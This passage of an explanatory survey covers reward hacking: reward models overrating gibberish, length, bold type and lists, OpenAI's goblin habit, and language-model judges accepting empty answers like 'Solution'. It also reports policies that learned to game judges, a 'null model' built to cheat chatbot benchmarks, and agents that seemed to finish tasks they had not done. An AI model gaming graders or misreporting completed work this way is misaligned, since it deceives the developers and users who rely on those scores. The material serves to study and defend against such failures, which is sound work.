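To test how much of a string is needed for a high score, the researchers took answers from the version with different numbering, cut them off at multiples of 256 tokens and scored each piece on the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative average scores. The average for longer pieces fluctuated at modest positive values and was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but it jumped to over 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

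A bonus for length would have raised the score gradually. The researchers conclude that the extreme score appears only when the sequence is long enough. But cutting an answer short also removes its ending, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the ending. The last 256 tokens may contain a pattern that scores well by itself or in combination with what comes before. Scoring the endings alone, or removing 256 tokens from the middle, would help distinguish these explanations.

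The training setup makes the jump less surprising. The policy could write at most 2,048 tokens, and the reward model scored only finished answers. If most answers ran to the limit, nothing in training rewarded a good score at 1,792 tokens. Anyone who checks a reward model only with short nonsense strings, or with the first part of a long one, could miss this kind of failure.

### Why random nonsense scores badly

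Reward models do not seem to give arbitrary scores to text unlike anything in their training data. The random strings were as long as the optimised ones and just as meaningless, yet none of them scored above GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model, and only 1% did on the Qwen-based one. The untrained policy with the shuffled vocabulary did even worse, averaging −18.15 on the Llama-based model. The shuffle stayed the same throughout training, so the whole rise from −18.15 to +43.78 came from changes in which tokens the policy chose.

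The single-token results are consistent with this. Most tokens are very odd answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and most score badly, so being unfamiliar isn't enough to earn text a high score.

The number of candidates grows with length. The number of possible strings of 2,048 tokens has more than 10,000 digits. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them scored higher than a good answer, random sampling would never find one, but more than 10⁹⁴⁰⁰ would exist, and a search that uses each score to choose what to try next can move towards them. Even on ordinary text, the scores from some reward models have an unusually long upper tail.

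The experiment shows that the reward model itself offers no protection if a search finds these strings. Ordinary training might not find them, though, because a normal policy has no scrambling step and developers usually use a KL penalty.

### Failures that people can read

Searches can also target bad answers that are closer to normal writing. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores high and a second scores low. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the second model's low score as a substitute for a human judgement that the response is poor.

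For each prompt, the researchers set a threshold T, the average score that the target model gives to ordinary responses. The policy's reward then depends on which side of the threshold a response falls:

- above T: R₁ − λR₂
- otherwise: R₁ − C

R₁ is the score from the target model and R₂ is the score from the second model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constant C ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

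With λ = 10, a response that scores 2 on the target and 1 on the second model gets a reward of 2 − 10 = −8. One that scores only 0.5 on the target but −3 on the second model gets 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. Once a response is above the threshold, lowering its score on the second model increases the reward far more than raising its target score by the same amount. The search therefore finds responses with undeserved good scores on the target, which need not be the highest scores the target can give. In a test with a simulated standard of quality, the method succeeded 93% of the time, but only 16% of the time when both models had equal weight and never without the threshold.

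Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, and each had a different weakness:

- The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma 2 gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt.
- Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, rewarded long responses with gibberish in the middle.
- Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored text without punctuation unexpectedly high.

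Christian and colleagues included the Skywork model among the ten they examined, and its highest-scoring single tokens were forms of "love", "life" and "joy". Nothing in that list suggests that the same model rewards a response for repeating the question.

An attack counted as successful if the reward model ranked two responses in the wrong order. Human annotators judged 50 pairs per method. By their judgments, a search designed to find errors succeeded on all the pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter one. Training a policy against each reward model for three times the ideal number of steps succeeded only 18 to 24% of the time. In the simulated test, the text from such overtrained policies was often good apart from small quirks such as excessive formatting.

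Language models acting as judges sometimes missed the errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a judge built on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama counted 24% of the attacks as successful, while human annotators counted 83%. For the other two models, its counts were close to the annotators' or higher.

Attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nvidia model didn't transfer to the other at all. Comparing several reward models can therefore help, since disagreement between them can serve as a warning sign. But the search for attacks also relies on such disagreement, so it can miss bad responses that both models score high, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

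### What retraining achieves

Successful attacks can serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad response with an ordinary response that scored above average, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

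Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on the original policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. The gain was mainly in stability, as the best quality a policy reached in the simulated setting rose only slightly. The score on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses, went from 83.29 to 83.99, so it barely reflected the repair.

Performance peaked at around 1,000 adversarial examples, perhaps because the examples are too similar to one another for more to help. The process takes 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. A simpler existing method, which trains the reward model to reject responses taken from other prompts, was competitive, although its training runs were less stable.

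A model retrained to resist one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues didn't test their retrained models against other kinds of standard attacks. In experiments on reward models and systems that rank search results, Tamber and colleagues find that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another. For instance, swapping tokens and inserting an irrelevant sentence exploit different weaknesses.

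Tamber and colleagues got better results by combining several kinds of attack in training: misspellings and word swaps, gradient-guided token changes, inserted text, and small disturbances to the model's internal representation of each token. This made the reward models more robust and improved their ordinary performance, and policies trained against them exploited them less. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards responses that the model scores wrongly, so the search needs no prior list of suspected weaknesses.

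All such results depend partly on how much searching the attacker does. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each round, because they found that a reward model can look more robust than it is when the attack budget is smaller.

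## How much of a high score comes from length, layout and favourite words?

The highest-scoring answers from a policy trained with a KL penalty are usually fluent and relevant, but part of their score can come from extra sentences, bold type or a favourite word. These features are harder to spot than code fragments because good answers contain them too.

### Splitting a gain by length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer outputs. They trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each conversation and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful.

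Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same band have nearly the same length, so a difference between their average scores before and after training must come from something else. Averaging these differences, with more weight on bands with more answers, gives the part of the score gain that length does not explain.

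| Dataset | Total gain in score | Gain within length bands | Share of gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |

The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow. On WebGPT, few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands, so the 98% figure is rough. Tripling the KL penalty kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The gain was much smaller, and length still accounted for 85% of it.

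### Rewarding length alone

The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1 point and an answer half as long earns 0.5, regardless of content. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the original policy's. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

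| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight original answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

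The sample outputs from ordinary training on the learned reward models show both improvement and padding. One question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The original policy chose paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options fail. Another question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The original policy answered with a single sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy added that falling could hurt, that some people choose to stay still and that some medical conditions cause movement at night.

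### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly. Always picking the longer response would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the trained reward model's score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs to see how this happened. On most pairs, the reward models scored the two responses about equally. Large score gaps in favour of the correct response appeared mainly where that response was longer, and most large gaps in the wrong direction also favoured the longer response. Length is easy to learn, and a reward model that learns little else from its data will rely on it heavily.

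Length accounts for a share of roughly ρ² of the score gained in training, where ρ is the correlation between score and length. This estimate assumes that scores and lengths together follow a normal distribution. The exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β then raises the average score r by Var(r)/β and the average length by Cov(r, length)/β. The ρ² share comes from converting the extra length into points at the rate at which score rises with length among the original answers, then dividing by the total gain.

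The calculation predicts shares of 52% for WebGPT, 30% for Stack and 45% for RLCD. The measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%, so length contributed considerably more in actual training than predicted. A policy probably learns to write longer outputs more easily than better ones.

Rebalancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often only partly helped. The correlation between length and score nearly vanished on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy on WebGPT dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed.

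### Bold type, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined six features besides length: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and agreeable openings such as "Sure". For each feature, they collected 200 responses that contained it, removed it, and recorded how often the original scored higher than the edited version. If the feature had no effect on a model's scores, the original would score higher about 50% of the time. The table shows the results for three open reward models built on Llama 3.

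| Feature | FsfairX | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5% | 98% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 50.5% | 84% |
| Emojis | 15% | 55% | 28% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 34.5% | 38% |
| Links | 64.5% | 27% | 62% |
| Agreeable openings | 59.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

All three give higher scores to bold type, but they differ on most other features. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining weakened the bias towards bold type and strengthened the bias towards lists.

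Very little data is enough to create such a bias. The researchers deleted every training example that contained the feature, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the feature and the other was the same text without it. With no such pairs, a new reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Nothing else in the data contradicted the added pairs, whereas in an ordinary dataset, examples of bad answers with lists would weaken the effect.

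The win rates measure how consistently a feature raises the score, but not by how much. If two responses are otherwise identical, the one with a 0.01-point bonus wins every time. Selection and training are better tests of the size of the effect, because there the feature competes with differences in content.

In best-of-n with a reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs, the share of winning responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training a policy had a larger effect. The researchers started with a policy that used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy to favour the better response in each pair, using pairs the reward model chose from the policy's own answers. After one pass, 4% of answers had bold type and 45% had lists.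 With three rounds of training on the same total number of prompts, and fresh answers generated and scored between rounds, the shares reached 27% and 56%.

The policy also seemed to improve. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts for length, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests, which have checkable answers, changed by less than four points. GPT-4 also favoured bold type and lists in the researchers' tests, so formatting may explain some of the rise on AlpacaEval 2.

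### Have newer reward models fixed this?

Developers now try to remove length bias from their training data, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that gave gibberish higher scores than GPT-5's answers. They used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 words and a padded correct one of about 480 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

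The oldest model usually picked the correct answer when it was padded but did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length. Several newer models had the opposite problem and were more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was padded. Some deduction for padding is reasonable, but it should not push a correct answer below a wrong one.

Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 across the five models. This is far below the 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72, though the comparison is loose because the prompts and policies differ. By the ρ² calculation, at a correlation of 0.10, length would account for about 1% of the gain at the start of training.

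Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy at choosing them by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on which language model's writing a response resembles. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others. For individual language models, this measure had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the score, equivalent to 4 to 16% of the variation in score rankings.

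*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models and three language-model judges with people. A language model rewrote responses to add length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the results to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models and language-model judges chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, a strong reward model's choices correlated with the feature at +0.36, and people's choices at −0.12.

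The averages don't show how much the results differed between features. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. People therefore mostly shared the models' very strong preference for lists.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, taken from a large collection of human votes. In each pair, people had rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. The models agreed with the people on between 20% and 51% of the pairs, with an average of 33%. The pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard, and they must include some careless votes against answers that really were better, but careless votes alone would not push agreement so far below 50%.

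### The goblins

A reward can also favour a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It included goblins in the check at the request of a safety researcher who had come across several. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

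The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to avoid taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

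The instructions explained some of the playfulness. To explain the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

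OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, which can pass on a habit after the original reward has been removed. In the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", along with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

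OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The case is unusual because the favoured feature was easy to count. One goblin in an answer is harmless, so a grader would have little reason to object. As with the wedding stories, the problem appears only across many answers.

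### Longer answers are often better

Length and structure are generally connected with quality, while mentions of goblins are not. A longer answer has room for more facts, steps and exceptions, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, when only one of two responses had structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that people voting on chatbot answers also tended to favour longer responses, bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. A reward model that ignored these features would predict people's choices less well.

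Whether longer answers score higher depends on what the reward model is trained for. When the goal is harmlessness, a short refusal is often the safest response. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness and found that its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and policies trained on it did not write longer answers.

Subtracting a length penalty from the score is a more direct test. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured the accuracy of FsfairX separately on pairs where the better response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. FsfairX was 95.1% accurate on the first kind and 77.9% on the second. Deducting a thousandth of a point per character changed these figures to 93.5% and 85.1%. The deduction helped FsfairX overall, but it caused some new errors on pairs where the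 longer response was better.

A stronger correction estimates the score a response would get for its length alone and subtracts it. Shinoda and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark with one set of pairs in which the better response has the more elaborate style and a second set in which it has the plainer style. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on the second set but fell from 88% to 60% on the first. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction had removed about as much useful information as bias.

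### From useful signal to padding

A useful feature can turn into padding once its benefits run out. Suppose the value of an answer x hundred words long is 1.2x − 0.2x². Extra words raise the value up to 300 words and lower it after that. A reward model trained on answers of 100 to 300 words could learn a straight line that rises by 0.4 points per 100 words.

| Words | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
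| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 600 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The score ranks every pair of answers correctly between 100 and 300 words, but ranks every pair in the wrong order above 300. A test on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem. A policy trained to keep raising the score would improve until its answers reached 300 words, then get worse as they grew longer.

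Padding can begin well before that point. People usually write longer answers because they have more to say, so length is a sign of content in their writing. A policy trained to raise its score can add words without adding content, so length becomes a less reliable sign of content even at lengths common in the training data.

Liu and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on an older reward model that had agreed with people on only 20% of the hard pairs. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while a separate judge's quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 4.24 to 4.29. They then edited the reward model to depend less on length and other surface features, and trained the original policy on the edited version. The answers averaged 285 words and the rating rose to 4.53. A second policy, built on Llama, reached nearly the same quality with either version of the reward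 model, but its answers were 27 words shorter with the edited one.

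## What do language-model judges rate highly that people would not?

Language-model judges also give top marks to outputs that hardly any person would accept, even though their written instructions, and the reference answers they often have, might be expected to make them harder to fool than reward models. Sometimes they accept an answer with no content at all. They also sometimes score a text highly because it has the surface features of a style, such as the props of a joke or the vocabulary of a literary novel.

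A language-model judge that accepts an empty answer, such as a colon as the solution to an equation, is clearly wrong. It is harder to show that a judge overrates a style, because people's tastes differ.

### A training run that ended in "Solution"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across the empty answers by accident, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy on questions with known answers, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, the judge returned YES or NO. The policy earned 1 point for a YES and nothing for a NO.

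The training run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", for which the judge kept returning YES.

The policy probably found this easily, because many ordinary solutions begin with the same words and it only had to learn to stop after them. Stopping gets more reward whenever the judge accepts the opener more often than the policy solves the problem. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time. A policy that solves fewer than about nine in ten of these problems therefore gets more reward by stopping there, and the incentive is greatest on the problems it solves least often.

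### Ten empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contain no answer, so every YES from a judge is an error. The responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five sets, two on general subjects and three on mathematics, from school arithmetic up to the AIME.

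The table compares the results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers that people have checked. The third column is an average over all ten answers and five sets. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
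| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o score almost the same on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty answers more than four times as often. Its verdicts on ordinary answers also agreed closely with those of human graders, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem.

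On average, o1 and Claude 4 accepted few empty answers, but their rates varied so much between question sets that testing on only one could make either model look safe. Claude 4 accepted under 1% of the empty answers on one general set but 28.2% on the AIME, where it answered YES to a single blank space 56.2% of the time. OpenAI's o1 accepted only 0.4% on the AIME but 17.6% on school arithmetic.

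Models built for grading did better on average, but not reliably. One of them, General-Verifier, accepted 9.7% of the empty answers overall but 87% of the "Thought process:" answers on the AIME.

### Why the reference answer didn't help

Language-model judges can accept a blank response as matching a reference answer such as 42, even though the comparison should be easy. This is probably because a capable judge also solves the problem itself. If its solution matches the reference answer, it may return YES even though the response contains no solution.

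Removing the question from the judge's prompt tests this well, because the judge then has nothing to solve. The share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which is of intermediate difficulty, and to zero on the AIME. On one of the general sets it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the judge must have another reason for accepting empty answers there. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics but warn that general questions often can't be graded without it.

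If this explanation is right, asking the judge to reason first should make it accept more empty answers, and this happened with the smaller Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. Its acceptance of empty answers rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on school arithmetic and from 22.1% to 51.6% on MATH. On the AIME, whose problems are probably too hard for a model of this size, the rate barely changed from 3.9%. Reasoning helped the 72-billion-parameter model, whose overall acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%.

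Larger models can also be worse at rejecting empty answers. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few empty answers and agreed well with human graders on ordinary ones. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty answers. The half-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were almost unrelated to those of human graders.

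Claude 4 doesn't fit the explanation well, since it did worst on the hardest problems. The judges may well err in more than one way.

### Retraining on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness by adding examples to the training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it NO. A typical example is a statement that one must find two sets and then their intersection, with neither set given. They combined these examples with 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained two Qwen2.5 models on them. None of the ten empty answers used in the test appeared in the new examples.

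The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't fall, and the smaller version's 94.5% was slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

The truncated solutions account for only part of the improvement. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, as an earlier grader had done, lowered the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions lowered it to 0.1%. They mattered more for the worst case, which had been 11.5% for the earlier grader. The labels on the ordinary examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which had itself accepted "Solution" as an answer, but its verdicts on real answers were good enough to train a grader much harder to fool.

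The repair covers opening phrases, and new ones are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases with numerical representations close to those of the known openers. GPT-4o answered YES to one of the results, "mental process", on 16.1% of the school arithmetic problems. They note that phrases typical of the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking, still need to be studied.

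### One answer to every question

Judges without a reference answer had failed in a similar way a year earlier. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the user asks, with the text written to game the judge. It achieved top-ranked results on three benchmarks that used GPT-4 models to judge chatbots, with an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

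AlpacaEval 2's length adjustment didn't protect against the constant text, because that text didn't get its score from being long. Correcting for one known bias doesn't fix a judge's other weaknesses.

The null model is also an extreme case because someone built its text on purpose, whereas the policy in Zhao and colleagues' training run arrived at "Solution" without anyone intending it. A person comparing two of the null model's answers would also easily see that they are identical. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* therefore presents its result mainly as a demonstration. It warns more about the risk that a developer who would profit from a high ranking could have a language model write less noticeable versions, and it calls for benchmarks to add protection against cheating.

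### How do 2026 judges do?

These judges are all old now, and newer ones make very few errors on some grading tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared several recent models under different prompts, with about 250 verdicts for each combination. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 made no errors, DeepSeek V4 Pro made one, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 13, all too lenient. The prompt could matter more than the model. A longer prompt raised DeepSeek's errors from 1 to 44, nearly all too strict.

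Recent judges also tend to agree with one another. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, had three language models judge every tested model's results on the same 1,000 tasks. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.4% of the results, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.9% and GPT-5.4 passed 62.3%. The judges ranked the tested models in much the same order, except among the closely matched leaders, where Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

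Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, and language-model judges did much worse in a test on computer code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three judges assessed patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 real software issues. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, runs tests to decide whether each patch works. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that failed these tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash 65.7% and GPT-5 mini 66%.

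If a quarter of all patches work and the judge accepts every one of those, accepting 40% of broken patches means that out of 100 patches it approves 25 that work and 30 that don't, so more than half of the approved patches are broken.

On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted failed patches more often on issues that few other agents had solved. The false acceptance rate was 38 to 48 points higher when no other agent had solved the issue than when all of them had.

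Better agents may make more convincing mistakes, but faulty tests would produce the same two patterns. If a test wrongly rejects sound patches, few agents will pass it, and the strong agents will have the most sound patches among their "failures". A judge that accepts those patches is right, though it is scored as wrong, so the true rates of false acceptance may be lower than the measured ones. Faulty tests don't explain why GPT-6 Sol did so much better than the other two judges on the same patches.

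A failed patch is a real attempt, so these results don't show whether a colon would still get a YES from a 2026 judge. The nearest recent equivalent is in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studied agents that appeared to finish a task but hadn't. On AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps, some agents only looked things up when the task required them to change a record. The judges took a long and complicated series of lookups as evidence that the work was done.

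The study measured the judges with AUROC, the chance that a judge puts a random pair of runs, one of each kind, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. On AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 and got worse with more information, falling to 0.274 with a checklist that included the rule that lookups alone can't complete such a task. The same checklist raised GPT-4o from 0.394 to 0.537, slightly better than guessing. Neither judge was among the newest when the study came out, but the failure resembles the earlier one, with the judges overrating a page of activity instead of an opener.

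### The joke that GPT-4.1 scored highest

There is no reference answer for whether a joke is funny. A 2025 experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, which GPT-4.1 scored. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists the experiment under the author name agg.

The first prompt asked only how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Qwen responded by repeating well-known jokes. The next prompt used a longer rubric that also gave points for originality. Qwen then wrote more absurd jokes and began adding a "bonus joke" at the end. One of these, involving a tiny alien spaceship, helped a joke score 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality, although agg did not find it funny.

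A third prompt went back to a single rating for humour but told GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. No joke scored above 9 out of 10, and two tied for the top score. Qwen seemed to have settled on jokes about people being swindled by the devil, so agg restarted the training from an earlier point. A few hours later, Qwen produced the winner, in which a cat with a laser pointer speaks, gets fired, takes up wizardry and opens portals to a "Realm of Snacks". The joke also includes a LinkedIn message sent by mistake and mice who form a union.

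The text has the ingredients of a joke, including surprise, a talking animal and a mundane detail at the end, but none of them sets up another. From the result, GPT-4.1 seems to have given marks for the surprises alone, since nobody asked Qwen for absurdity in the final version.

Readers of the experiment tried other prompts and judges. One asked Claude 3.7 about the winning joke and got a score of 6 out of 10 and a confused explanation of the humour. When the same reader told Claude that it would see many jokes, good and bad, and had to be completely honest about each, the score dropped to 3, and Claude correctly criticised the joke as a string of unrelated ideas. But another attempt with Claude produced the same criticism and a score of 7. Another reader tried several prompts on OpenAI's models and found none that reliably brought the jokes below 7 or 8, even when the prompt explicitly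 said that non-sequiturs aren't funny.

The verdict therefore depends on the prompt, but a better prompt doesn't reliably correct it. Claude's score of 7 casts particular doubt on the idea that a written critique keeps the score accurate.

Language-model judges can also overrate text that hasn't been optimised against them. A reader asked o4-mini for a joke with all the humour in the last line, and it wrote about a home laboratory for analysing wheat proteins whose owner was looking for family history in a sourdough starter. The reader couldn't make sense of it. GPT-4o and Claude preferred it to the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, while Gemini rated it slightly lower.

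Judges can recognise complete nonsense, even though they overrate text that is fluent, busy and pointless. When the goal was reversed and a policy had to write the least funny joke possible, one run ended with a question about a coffee bean followed by lines of repeated meaningless syllables. o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. An off-the-shelf model's funniness ratings can also agree substantially with those of human experts on short conversational texts that nobody has optimised.

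*jokegen2-1t-rl*, a later joke-writing project, tried to block some of the shortcuts in advance. It trained Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking with rubrics that reward specific detail and a real turn in the joke, among other things. Another rubric forbids the model to signal laughter, explain the joke or hedge, though a ban like this only works for tricks that someone has thought of. According to the project's notes, the model would otherwise learn to put something like "lmao" and a skull emoji after everything.

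### Götterdämmerung in the rain

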